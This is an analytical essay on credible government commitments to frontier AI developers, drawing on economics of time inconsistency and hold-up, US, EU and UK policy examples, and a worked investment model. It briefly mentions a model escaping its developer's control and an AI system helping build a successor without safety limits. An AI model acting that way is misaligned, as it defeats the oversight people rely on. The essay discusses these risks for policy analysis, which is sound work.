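# Credible government commitments to AI developers on safety obligations, compute access and certification

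## What governments promise AI developers, and why the promises may not hold

A commitment is a promise about one's own future conduct. It is credible when others expect the promiser to keep it, either because doing so will still be in the promiser's interest or because something will prevent or penalise a breach. Governments find it hard to make credible commitments because the power to grant a right usually includes the power to withdraw it. This problem arises in AI policy because governments ask a few companies to take on expensive safety duties that last for years, and can offer stable rules, computing resources and recognised certificates in return. A company that doubts the government will keep its promises has a reason to do less to meet those duties.

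*Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989), the best-known historical study of the problem, compares the English Crown's borrowing before and after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which gave Parliament a central and lasting role in government. In 1604–05 the Crown forced its subjects to lend it £111,891, nominally for one year, and it still owed £20,363 of it in December 1609. After 1688 the Crown needed the assent of Parliament, which represented people with wealth to lend, to change the terms of its agreements. Government borrowing rose more than tenfold in nine years. North and Weingast concluded that a rule affects investment quite differently when the ruler can readily revise it than when he cannot.

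In *Institutions and Credible Commitment*, Douglass North later set out two ways a promise can be credible, which he took from the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle. A commitment has motivational credibility if the parties still want to honour it when the time comes, and imperative credibility if they cannot do otherwise, like Ulysses tied to the mast. Reputation mostly provides the motivational kind, and North and Weingast thought it too weak to work alone, because a king at war who is unsure of surviving cares little about next year's credit. *The Dilemma of Government Responsiveness* (1988), an article on policy in general, traces the same weakness to a government's ability to change direction under new pressure. Its example is Western governments that threaten to withhold support from dictators and then relent. An election or a serious AI accident could create such pressure today. Economists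 call it time inconsistency when the policy that is best to announce is no longer best to carry out once others have acted on it.

### Frontier developers and compute

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. Lawmakers define the category in several ways, and one common test is whether training a model takes more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Anthropic would add a test of company size. Its proposed rules would cover only developers of very large models that have more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the law should cover large developers as companies rather than particular models or uses. Whether the law covers companies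 or models affects how long a promise can last, because a promise about one model loses its value when the next model replaces it.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists compute, short for computing power, as one of three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms. It explains that governments take a special interest in compute because chips are physical objects from a highly concentrated supply chain, so a state can deny them to a company, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy. Compute access means the ability to obtain and run AI chips. It depends on export licences, building sites, electricity and sometimes publicly owned machines, all of which governments influence.

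### Three kinds of promise

Developers ask most openly for a promise that safety obligations will stay within stated limits. A safety obligation is a duty to test, secure, report on, audit or withhold a model. In the United States, the usual way to set such a limit is preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. In *A blueprint for a federal framework*, OpenAI asks Congress for a national law that provides "both robust safeguards and regulatory certainty". State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to an industry count in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

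The FRONTIER Act, a House bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, puts the promise into legal text. Section 9(b) would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers regarding incident reports, outside audits or openness about risks. A draft the two members circulated in June offered a three-year freeze on state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Senate negotiators were working on a similar exchange in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would put a duty of care on AI firms and let the federal government block unsafe models, while overriding state AI laws.

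A second promise is continued access to compute, but government approval to buy chips does not guarantee delivery. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 AI chips to approved customers in China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. As of May none of those chips had shipped, and Nvidia said that it had since halted H200 shipments to China. The roundup also reports that in November the department issued a rule against a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres, and that members of Congress circulated text for a permanent ban on sales of the most advanced chips. Developers in the United States face a more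 local risk to their compute access. Voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres in the November 2026 elections, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

Governments can also promise to honour a certificate, a formal finding by a regulator or an authorised body that a developer or model meets a standard. Anthropic's draft federal bill comes close to such a promise. Outside evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, would regularly review each large developer and its models. The government could then block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce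 Department could seek to block a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. A developer would therefore know in advance the few grounds on which it could lose the right to sell a reviewed model.

Most of what such a certificate would need does not exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's plan for specifying preemption in far more detail than measurement methods, thresholds or the institutions that would assess models. If Congress adopted the plan as written, developers would be protected from state law before the testing was in place.

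### Two directions of failure

A government can fail a developer by tightening its terms after the developer has spent money on the old ones. It may add duties, withdraw a licence or reopen an approval. If the developer cannot recover that money, it is open to hold-up, in which a partner worsens the terms knowing that the developer can no longer walk away. The loss falls on the company and its investors. The FRONTIER Act shows how fast terms can change even before a law exists. On 19 November, less than four months after introducing the bill and just after her party had won both houses of Congress, Trahan published an outline that replaced the bill's ceiling on state protections with a floor, so that state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. No developer had a legal right to the July text, but any that had relied on it would have prepared for the wrong rules.

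The opposite failure is loosening, where a government drops or delays duties that others relied on. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies that built powerful models to share safety details with the government, but according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), this oversight disappeared with the change of administration. The public lost a source of warning. A careful developer can also lose, because it has paid for work that its rivals no longer have to match.

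In 2026 the European Union postponed AI rules shortly before they were due to apply. Its AI Act had set 2 August 2026 as the start of duties for high-risk systems, which include many tools for hiring and credit scoring. On 24 July the Union published an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that moved this date to 2 December 2027 for most such systems. Solicitors Journal's *EU AI Act changes complicate compliance efforts* (2026) points out that firms that had prepared for the old duties had nine days to adjust. The delay also widened an exemption. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that, under Article 111(2), a high-risk system already on the market before the start date comes under the Act only if its maker significantly changes the design afterwards, with a separate rule for systems that public authorities use. A firm that had put off compliance could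 thus sell for sixteen more months and keep its product outside the high-risk rules as long as it didn't significantly change the design.

These duties fall mainly on the makers of products for sensitive uses. Providers of general-purpose models have had their own duties since August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine them began on schedule in August 2026. The Omnibus also tightened the law in places by adding bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material.

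### Who can promise, and who can undo

How long a promise lasts depends a good deal on which body made it. The table gives the main cases.

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Executive** | The president promises by order or accord. This president or the next can revoke it; Congress can override it. | The Commission promises by guidance or by proposing a law. It can revise its guidance; Parliament and Council can amend or reject the proposal. | Ministers promise by policy statement or agreement. They or their successors can change course. |
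| **Legislature** | Congress promises by statute. A later Congress can repeal it with the president's signature, or with two-thirds of each house against a veto. | Parliament and Council promise by regulation. They can amend it, normally on a Commission proposal. | Parliament promises by Act. Any later Parliament can repeal it by simple majority. |
| **Agency** | Agencies promise by rule, licence or approval. The agency can change these by the procedure that the law requires; Congress can overrule it. | EU and national authorities and testing bodies promise by decision or certificate. The issuing body can withdraw it on legal grounds. | Regulators promise under powers from Parliament. The regulator can revise its decisions within those powers; Parliament can change the powers. |
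| **State or other government** | States promise by statute or permit. The state can repeal it, as can voters in some states; Congress can displace it. | Member states promise sites, power and public machines. They can change their minds within EU law. | Devolved governments and local councils promise planning consent and local support. They can change policy; Parliament can override them. |

Courts can also strike down many of these acts, though a British court cannot strike down an Act of Parliament.

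The top row contains the least binding commitments, including the voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 and a British promise of legislation. In January 2025, *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) referred to a "forthcoming" UK bill on frontier AI, but the government's AI update of September 2026 lists no such bill. Legislation takes longer to reverse, but the European case shows that it can still be changed. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, as TechTarget's *EU AI Act compliance deadline is here* (2026) reports, and the change became law eight months later. Its supporters argued, reasonably, that the technical standards firms needed in order to comply were not ready.

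The federal government can promise AI developers uniform national rules without having the votes in Congress to override state laws. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" ones from certain federal broadband funds. White House pressure can also stop a state bill without any federal law. A Utah bill would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It passed a House committee without dissent, but the White House then wrote to the state senate's majority leader to oppose it. The bill died in the state senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. The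 next president could revoke the order and stop opposing state bills.

### Why a safety regime might need such promises

A developer must pay to secure its systems and test a model before release, while the benefits of a safer industry arrive over years, if at all, and go largely to other people. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes a mismatch in the frontier industry between short-term competitive pressure and long-term safety. A company that expects a safety duty to end after the next election will sensibly meet it in the cheapest way and put off anything that takes years to build.

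Developers also cannot take back information they have disclosed, even if the government later drops its side of the arrangement. Both the 2023 American order and the EU's AI Act required companies to give officials some information before or during training. Sastry and colleagues warn that government oversight of compute creates opportunities for sensitive commercial and strategic information to leak.

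Developers are also racing each other, and one that slows down to test may lose customers and staff to one that does not. *The AI Risk Spectrum* argues that even a willing company cannot credibly promise to maintain safety standards without outside enforcement, so each company has reason to doubt the others. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a simple version of this problem using game theory. One player builds a general model, a second adapts it for a particular use, and the two share the profit. In some versions of the game, minimum safety levels for both players make the product safer and leave both players better off, because each can count on the other's effort. The two would then be willing to pay for regulation, up to their joint gain.

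In the same model, if the legal minimum applies only to the second player and is set too low, the first player cuts its own spending on safety, and the product ends up less safe than it would have been with no rule. Stability alone therefore doesn't make a rule worth having. The model also treats regulation as fixed from outside the game, so it leaves out doubt about whether the government will keep the rule. If either player expects the government to abandon the minimum, it gives the other player little assurance.

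*From Principles to Rules* (2024) argues that the handful of frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty. They do seem to have the resources, and sudden changes probably hurt small firms more. But a company that can handle uncertainty may still respond to it by spending less on safety or disclosing less. The case for firm promises therefore has to rest much more on how they affect developers' behavior than on sympathy for developers' costs.

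### The proposed "grand bargain"

In *The AI Grand Bargain*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay, Buchanan and Collins (2025) propose an exchange on a larger scale. They argue that American AI companies have reached the limit of what private money can do alone. Ben Buchanan was special adviser on AI in the Biden White House, where Tantum Collins worked on technology at the National Security Council. The essay discloses that Buchanan also advises AI companies, including Anthropic.

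Electricity is the largest item on the government's side. The essay cites an Anthropic estimate that AI in the United States will need 50 gigawatts of new power by 2028, about as much as Argentina uses. The government would speed up permits and grid connections, and the companies would pay for the construction. The government would also admit more foreign scientists and help companies protect their models from foreign spies by sharing intelligence about hacking attempts, helping to vet staff and advising on security.

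The companies would help defence and intelligence agencies adopt their most advanced systems, lend them technical experts, and explain the technology to officials who understand it poorly. Companies that work directly with the government on national security would meet strict security standards. Both sides would extend the voluntary safety testing that companies already carry out with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a body in the Commerce Department. Safety is a fairly small part of this exchange, and Buchanan and Collins do not propose any binding duty on companies in return for the electricity or the visas.

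They also propose no way to make the bargain outlast one administration. They write that everyone involved should prepare for "constant renegotiation and rebalancing", since the technology is developing unpredictably and officials will have to experiment. That may be sound policy advice, but it leaves each side relying on the other's continued interest, which is what North calls motivational credibility. Their own account of 2025 suggests how fragile this is. In July the Trump administration reversed an April decision to cut China off from newer AI chips. It left in force a Biden memorandum on the use of AI in national security, but made little progress on its provisions and removed some of the experts who were vital to carrying it out, so a promise could lapse in practice without anyone revoking it. Energy is the hardest case for their proposal. Both administrations said they wanted more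 power for AI, but the budget law of July 2025 and executive actions gutted key parts of the expansion that Biden had begun.

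## When a government gains by breaking its word

The bargain that Buchanan and Collins propose depends on both sides still wanting it in later years. A government's reasons for wanting it can weaken once a developer has spent its money, because the government then benefits from the spending whether or not it keeps its word. Economists have studied this problem as both time inconsistency and hold-up.

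### Time inconsistency

Kydland and Prescott gave the standard account of time inconsistency in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). They call a policy "consistent" if, at each date, it is the best choice given what people have already done and that later policymakers will choose in the same way. A consistent policy usually leaves society worse off than a policy that the government fixed in advance and could not change.

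A simplified version of their proof has two years. In year one a developer chooses how much to spend on safety, x. In year two the government chooses its terms, π, such as how much compute access to grant. Social welfare, S, depends on both. A government that chooses in year two treats x as fixed and picks the terms at which

∂S/∂π = 0

The developer foresees the terms, however, so x depends on π. A government that could bind itself in year one would count this effect too, and would pick the terms at which

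∂S/∂π + (∂S/∂x)(dx/dπ) = 0

The added term is the welfare gain from the extra safety spending that better terms bring about. The developer has already done this spending by year two, so a government that decides in year two ignores this gain. The two conditions give the same answer only if the terms have no effect on spending or the spending has no effect on welfare. The developer can foresee this in year one, so a promise of better terms does not persuade it to spend more.

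A tax example in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) shows how large the damage can be. People decide in one year how much to save, and the government sets taxes the next year. By then a tax on income from savings cannot reduce the amount saved, while a tax on wages still discourages work. A government that needs a lot of revenue therefore takes all the income from savings before it taxes wages. People foresee this and save nothing, so the government must raise the whole sum from wages. Wage taxes end up higher than under a binding promise to tax savings moderately, and everyone is worse off.

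The government in this example wants only what is best for its citizens. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, identifies this as the surprising part of the result. Kydland and Prescott found the problem even in a society of identical households, without the more obvious causes of a greedy ruler or a government torn between groups with conflicting goals. A developer may therefore have good reason to doubt a promise from officials it considers honest and competent.

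Kydland and Prescott give an example from the energy industry that resembles the position of an AI developer. In the 1970s some people proposed taxing away the "excessive" profits of oil companies, correctly arguing that the tax could not affect past decisions. Kydland and Prescott replied that companies would expect similar measures in the future and invest less in new sources of oil. They suspected that fear of future price controls was already reducing this investment, though they did not test the claim.

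"Rules Rather than Discretion" also gives an example of a government that is too lenient. Suppose it would be best if nobody built houses on a flood plain, but once houses stand there, it is worth building dams and levees to protect them. People who know this will build, and the government will then pay for the dams and levees. A deadline for AI safety duties can fail in the same way. If most firms are unprepared when the date arrives, enforcing the law would force useful products off the market, so the government prefers to postpone the deadline. Firms that expect a postponement have little reason to prepare. The European Union's delay of its high-risk rules fits this pattern only in part, because the technical standards that firms needed were also late.

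Kydland and Prescott concluded that policymakers should follow rules, preferably ones simple enough that everyone can see when someone breaks them. They also suggested making the rules slow to change except in an emergency, for example by having Congress pass monetary and fiscal policy rules that take effect only after two years.

### Hold-up

Hold-up arises when a company makes an investment that is worth much more inside one relationship than outside it, and no contract fully protects the company's share of the return. The company can walk away from poor terms before it invests, but once the money is spent, it will accept any terms that leave it better off than abandoning the project, so its partner can demand a larger share. If the company expects this, it invests too little or not at all, even though both sides would have gained from the investment.

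The textbook case is Fisher Body, which made car bodies for General Motors. On the usual account, Fisher used a surge in demand in the 1920s to extract better terms, and General Motors ended the problem by buying the company in 1926. The economist Ronald Coase sharply disputed this history, but the reasoning does not depend on it.

Contracts leave gaps mainly because the parties cannot foresee every circumstance. This problem is severe in AI, where nobody can specify today what a safety test should require of a model built in 2030. Economists including Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole have argued that a sufficiently complex contract can solve hold-up even when the parties cannot describe future events. Oliver Hart and John Moore replied that this solution fails if the parties can renegotiate. A government can nearly always reopen a deal and, unlike a private partner, may also be able to change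 the law that governs the deal.

Hold-up, unlike time inconsistency, requires the two sides to have opposing interests, since one gains what the other loses. The problem is also worse when more of the investment's value depends on the relationship. A developer that protects its models against theft keeps much of the benefit if the government breaks its word, because it wanted to keep rivals from stealing them anyway. It keeps much less from paying for tests for dangers that mainly threaten other people. Doubts about whether the government will keep its word should therefore reduce spending on these tests more than spending on security, although the public may need the tests more.

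### A worked example

Suppose that a developer must spend $2 billion now on security and testing. In return the government promises access, for instance to power and licensed chips, that is worth $400 million to the developer at the end of each of the next ten years. The developer discounts future money at 8 per cent a year, so it values $1.08 next year as much as $1 today. Let p be the reversal risk, the probability in each year that the government withdraws the access for good. Assume that a reversal also wipes out the benefit of the year in which it happens. The value of the promise today, in billions of dollars, is then

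V = 0.4 × [q + q² + … + q¹⁰] = 0.4 × q(1 − q¹⁰)/(1 − q), where q = (1 − p)/1.08

With no reversal risk, q is 0.926 and the sum in brackets is 6.71, so the promise is worth $2.68 billion. With a risk of 10 per cent a year, q falls to 0.833 and the sum to 4.19. The promise is then worth only $1.68 billion, so the developer does not invest. The table gives the main results and two ways to restore the investment.

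| Case | Value of the promise | Gain or loss after spending $2bn | Does the developer invest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reversal risk | $2.68bn | +$0.68bn | Yes |
| 10% risk each year | $1.68bn | −$0.32bn | No |
| 6.2% risk each year | $2.00bn | 0 | Break-even |
| 10% risk, with $0.69bn paid on reversal | $2.00bn | 0 | Break-even |
| 10% risk, with two years' notice of reversal | $2.03bn | +$0.03bn | Yes, just |

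The investment can be worthwhile even if there is a substantial risk that the government will break its promise. At the break-even risk of 6.2 per cent a year, the chance that the government reverses at some point in the ten years is about 47 per cent. At 10 per cent a year, it is about 65 per cent. A commitment device can therefore be useful if it lowers the annual risk by a few percentage points, even if a determined government could still get round it.

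The payment in the fourth row works like insurance, because the developer receives it only if the government reverses. A dollar due at the end of the year of reversal is worth about 47 cents today, which is p/(1 − p) times the sum in brackets. Dividing the $0.323 billion shortfall by 0.466 gives a payment of $0.69 billion. This payment covers the shortfall only on average. A developer that lost its access in the first year would have spent $2 billion and got $0.69 billion back, while one that lost it in the tenth year would collect more than the $400 million it had lost. A payment that shrinks as the developer recovers its costs would match the losses better. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays at 10 per cent, but a government that has to pay compensation may reverse less often.

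The last row uses Kydland and Prescott's two-year delay. The government is just as likely to decide on a reversal in any year, but the decision takes effect two years later. The developer can count on the first two years of access, and the risk to each later year is smaller. In this example, the notice period benefits the developer slightly more than the $0.69 billion payment and requires no compensation from the government. It helps only if the government cannot waive it, and a government facing a serious accident would be tempted to.

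Hold-up can also stop the investment without any formal withdrawal. Suppose the government halves the value of the access right after the developer has spent its $2 billion. The developer would stay, since $200 million a year is better than nothing. But ten years of the reduced access would have a present value of only $1.34 billion, so a developer that foresaw the cut would not have invested.

### When reputation is enough

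A government may keep its word because it wants developers to trust it next time. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes how economists in the 1980s used the theory of repeated games to show that, under some conditions, a government free to change its policy could still keep inflation low to protect its reputation.

The condition is easiest to state for a government that expects to deal with developers indefinitely. Let G be its one-off gain from breaking a promise, such as revenue or popularity. Let B be what it gains each year from developers' cooperation, for example early access to their models and information about dangerous capabilities. Let δ be the weight it puts on a benefit next year compared with the same benefit today. If a breach ends cooperation for good, the government loses B next year, the year after and so on, which is worth δB + δ²B + δ³B + … today. It therefore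 keeps its word if

G ≤ δB/(1 − δ)

When δ is 0.9, the right-hand side is 9B. The government will resist any temptation worth up to nine years of cooperation.

Governments can lose elections, however. Suppose this one has an even chance of losing office every four years and does not care what happens to its successors. If the risk is the same each year, its chance of surviving any given year is about 0.84, since 0.84⁴ is about 0.5. The weight it puts on next year falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.84, or about 0.757, and the bound falls from 9B to about 3B. The government would now gain from a breach worth five years of cooperation, which is above the new bound but below the old one.

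A developer also has less reason to trust a government's promise as an election approaches. If the risk of losing office falls entirely at the end of each four-year term, the bound is about 4.1B in the first year of a term and 2.3B in the last. North and Weingast's king at war, who may soon lose his throne, is the extreme case.

These figures assume the harshest possible response from developers. If they withdrew cooperation for only three years after a breach, the bound for a government sure of staying in office would be 2.4B instead of 9B. Developers that compete with one another may not sustain even a three-year withdrawal, since any company that stops cooperating leaves the government's favour to its rivals. Reputation also fails to restrain the government if everyone knows when the relationship will end. In the final year the government has no future cooperation to lose by breaking its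 word, so developers do not cooperate then. That removes the government's reason to keep its word the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year.

The assumption that a government cares nothing for the time after it leaves office is too pessimistic for a party that expects to return to power. A sudden rise in G, the political gain from breaking its word, is probably the bigger danger to a government's reputation. After a serious AI accident, the gain from tough new measures could exceed any bound that had held before.

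### Making a breach costly

If reputation is too weak, a government can try to change its own incentives. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives the most systematic account of how it might do so in connection with AI. The paper examines how the United States could convince a rival that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten the rival's survival, so that the rival does not attack first to prevent this. Because the paper is about promises between states, its ideas need some adjustment before they apply to a government's promise to a company.

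The framework starts from *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, in which Fearon (1997) examined how leaders can make other states believe them. A leader can tie hands by creating costs that he will suffer later if he does not follow through, such as voters' anger. Or he can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops. Patell and Guest add two further kinds of cost from later work by Kai Quek. The four kinds differ in when the government incurs the cost and in whether keeping the promise changes its size. The examples in the table's last column apply the framework to AI developers and do not come from Patell and Guest's paper.

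| Kind of cost | When the government pays | Effect of keeping the promise | Possible example with a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | It avoids the cost | A public pledge that voters would punish it for breaking |
| Sunk costs | Now | None | The expense of opening a model-testing institute |
| Instalment costs | Later, once or repeatedly | None | Fixed yearly payments to run the institute |
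| Reducible costs | Now | It recovers some or all of the cost | A deposit with a third party, which returns it if the government complies |

Patell and Guest's game shows why the third column matters so much. Suppose an aggressive state would gain V by attacking once it has powerful AI, and m is the cost of the signal. If the state incurs m only when it attacks, it will hold back as long as m is at least V. If m is a sunk cost, attacking yields V − m and holding back yields −m, so attacking is better however large m is. Sunk costs also fail to distinguish aggressive states from peaceful ones. An aggressive state has even more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding an early war, so it will incur any cost a peaceful state would and wait to attack. Instalment costs have the same weakness.

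A signal can reveal what a government wants, or it can change what the government will do. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with clarifying this distinction between signalling and commitment. In Patell and Guest's game, a large enough penalty for breach makes peaceful and aggressive states behave alike, so the rival cannot tell which kind it faces but no longer needs to. For a developer deciding whether to spend $2 billion, this kind of commitment is more useful than a signal of intent, because the developer does not have to judge whether officials are sincere.

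A single action can both cost a government money upfront and change its later incentives. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilising troops costs money whatever happens, but also changes a state's later choices by raising its chance of winning a war. Setting up a testing institute could work similarly if its equipment and staff were of little use without developers' cooperation, because the government would lose part of the institute's value by driving developers away. Developers would not have this protection if the institute could do its work equally well by compulsion.

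Patell and Guest consider reducible costs among the more promising signals because they do not rely on anyone's willingness to punish the government. Their main example is an escrow, in which a third party holds assets that the government forfeits if it breaks its word. Because the government might wait until it got the assets back and then break its promise, they suggest placing AI chips in a foreign jurisdiction indefinitely while the United States goes on using them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips after a breach. However, a deposit large enough to deter a breach may be politically impossible, and a sufficiently powerful state might take the chips back by force. If the promise is to a developer, the government could recover a deposit held by an institution on its own territory without force, by passing a law.

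Patell and Guest's strongest device is a foreclosure guarantee, an action that makes breach difficult or impossible rather than disadvantageous. One version is to build AI systems that lack dangerous capabilities or reliably refuse to use them against other countries. They list serious obstacles to this: developers cannot yet make refusal reliable, outsiders would struggle to verify it or rule out secret systems, and an AI system under such limits might help build a successor without them. A government dealing with a company can partly foreclose breach more simply, by delivering the benefit early. It cannot refuse to supply chips that the developer already owns and runs, though it can still restrict their use. But early delivery moves the risk of a broken promise from the developer to the government.

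### Changes of power and of government

All these devices face two problems. In the "power shift" problem, the promise has to hold even after the government making it has become much stronger. A penalty that looks heavy now may be trivial to a country that powerful AI has made far richer. In the "type shift" problem, the people in charge change, or change their minds, so even a truthful signal about today's government is weak evidence about a later one. Patell and Guest give a formal limit for the second problem. The rival stays peaceful only if the chance that a restrained state turns aggressive is no more than the cost of war divided by the loss from a later attack. If that loss would be twenty times the cost of war, the rival can tolerate a chance of at most 5 per cent.

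The type shift problem applies to governments almost unchanged, because elections replace them on a known timetable. Like Patell and Guest's limit, the 6.2 per cent break-even risk in the worked example is the largest chance of betrayal at which it still makes sense to cooperate. The power shift problem applies in a milder form. A government gains bargaining power once the developer has spent money it cannot recover, and the government's gain from a breach can grow with the value of AI. A fixed payment of $0.69 billion might deter a breach in the first year but have little effect by the eighth, if control over compute had by then become worth far more to the government.

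They also question whether American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary. Voters may be no more eager to defend a promise to a large technology company, especially after an accident. Public anger could be a stronger restraint on a government that wants to loosen safety duties, because it would be letting down the voters themselves.

Other parts of the framework do not apply to developers. A developer cannot threaten war, but it can withhold investment and information, move some of its work abroad, or sue. States have no comparable court to enforce their promises to one another. The sums are also smaller, so a penalty large enough to matter is easier to arrange. Patell and Guest observe that, under realistic uncertainty, a rival may need only partial reassurance, and only until circumstances change. This applies even more to a developer, which can accept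 a known risk for a higher payoff and needs the promise to last only until it has recovered its costs.

### What the models leave out

The worked example assumes that the risk of reversal is constant and known. In practice, the risk rises and falls with elections and accidents, and a developer can only guess at it. Governments also tend to weaken promises gradually, through delays, extra conditions or smaller budgets, which makes it harder to tell when a breach has occurred and what penalty is due. The example also leaves out some of the developer's choices, such as spending the $2 billion in stages and stopping if the government's conduct worsens, though the public would then get the safety work later.

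All the models treat the government as a single actor, but a developer deals with several bodies that can undo one another's promises. The models also tend to count every reversal as a loss to the developer or to society, even though new facts sometimes give a government good reason to change its terms.

These papers contain little about competition between developers. If several developers face the same doubtful promise, each has to guess whether the others will invest. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* models two companies that depend on each other, but they agree on how to divide the revenue before either invests and can't reopen the division later, which rules out hold-up between them.

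The investment example's largest omission is that developers can break promises too. If the government moves first, by building grid connections or granting permits, the developer can take the benefit and then cut its safety budget. The government may not notice, because officials can see a power line more easily than they can judge the quality of a company's internal tests. The reputation condition also applies to the developer. With an 8 per cent discount rate and an open-ended arrangement, a developer would keep its promise if the gain from breaking it were worth no more than 12.5 years of the government's cooperation. If the developer expects the government to abandon the arrangement with a probability of 10 per cent a year, that limit falls to five years. Developers therefore have less reason to keep their promises when the government cannot make its own credible.

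## Executive orders, voluntary accords and testing agreements

Governments can make some promises without a legislative vote. Since 2023, American presidents have dealt with AI developers partly through executive orders, which instruct federal agencies, and joint pledges, in which companies announce what they will do. Federal officials have also signed testing agreements with individual developers. All of these can be made and dropped quickly, so a developer that accounts for the risk of reversal should spend little money in reliance on them.

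| Instrument | Who signs | What anyone can enforce | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Executive order** | The president alone | The president can make agencies obey it. Companies and citizens usually gain no right to sue. | A president revokes it, or agencies let it lapse. |
| **Joint pledge** | Company executives, sometimes with the president | Almost nothing, unless a company lies to the public about what it has done | A company stops complying. |
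| **Testing agreement** | An agency and one developer | Possibly confidentiality terms, but not continued testing | Either side stops cooperating or asks for new terms. |

### Executive orders

An executive order binds the agencies under the president. It can bind private companies only by directing an agency to use a power that Congress has already granted. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to impose its reporting duty on developers. Presidents have also used orders to offer developers federal sites for data centres.

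President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office in January 2025, according to Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* (2026). Revocation did not automatically undo agencies' earlier actions, so another order that month, which the U.S. Code reproduces, required officials to review every policy, regulation and other action that agencies had taken because of Biden's order. The underlying law stayed in place, so a later president could try to restore the reporting duty with a new order under it.

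Trump's order on frontier models, Executive Order 14409, nearly failed before he signed it. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), the White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to a signing on 21 May 2026 and cancelled it about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already on their way. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, had called Trump that morning. He reportedly passed on industry fears that voluntary review would turn into licensing, although the draft expressly ruled out any licensing requirement.

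Trump signed a revised version without ceremony on 2 June. The draft had allowed the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer released it to other trusted partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that the signed order allows up to 30 days and that some in the industry had pushed for 14. A developer that had planned its releases around the draft would have set aside two months more than necessary for government access.

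*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified measure of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers may then give the government early access and help it choose the trusted partners. Section 5(c) provides that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States, and section 5(b) makes the programme depend on available funds. The order calls for confidentiality and intellectual-property protections, but a developer whose model officials leaked or kept for 60 days would have no claim under the order itself and would need a separate agreement or another law.

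Section 3(c) promises developers less than it appears to. It states that nothing in section 3 authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models, but this governs only how to read that section. It does not limit the powers agencies hold under other laws, and section 5(a) expressly preserves those powers.

The government used such powers within weeks. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (Gao, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai, describes a mid-June directive from the Commerce Department's export-control bureau that forced Anthropic to take two top models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline. In late June, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners at the government's request, and officials approved access case by case.

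Neither step contradicted the order's wording, and the government did not revoke or amend anything, but together the steps left the programme barely voluntary. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that the result was a "soft compliance" system in which a company cannot really refuse once the White House sees a national security risk. According to SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*, Dean Ball, a policy writer who helped write the administration's AI Action Plan, similarly argues that the programme has become an involuntary approval regime and that nobody knows what a developer must do to get a model cleared.

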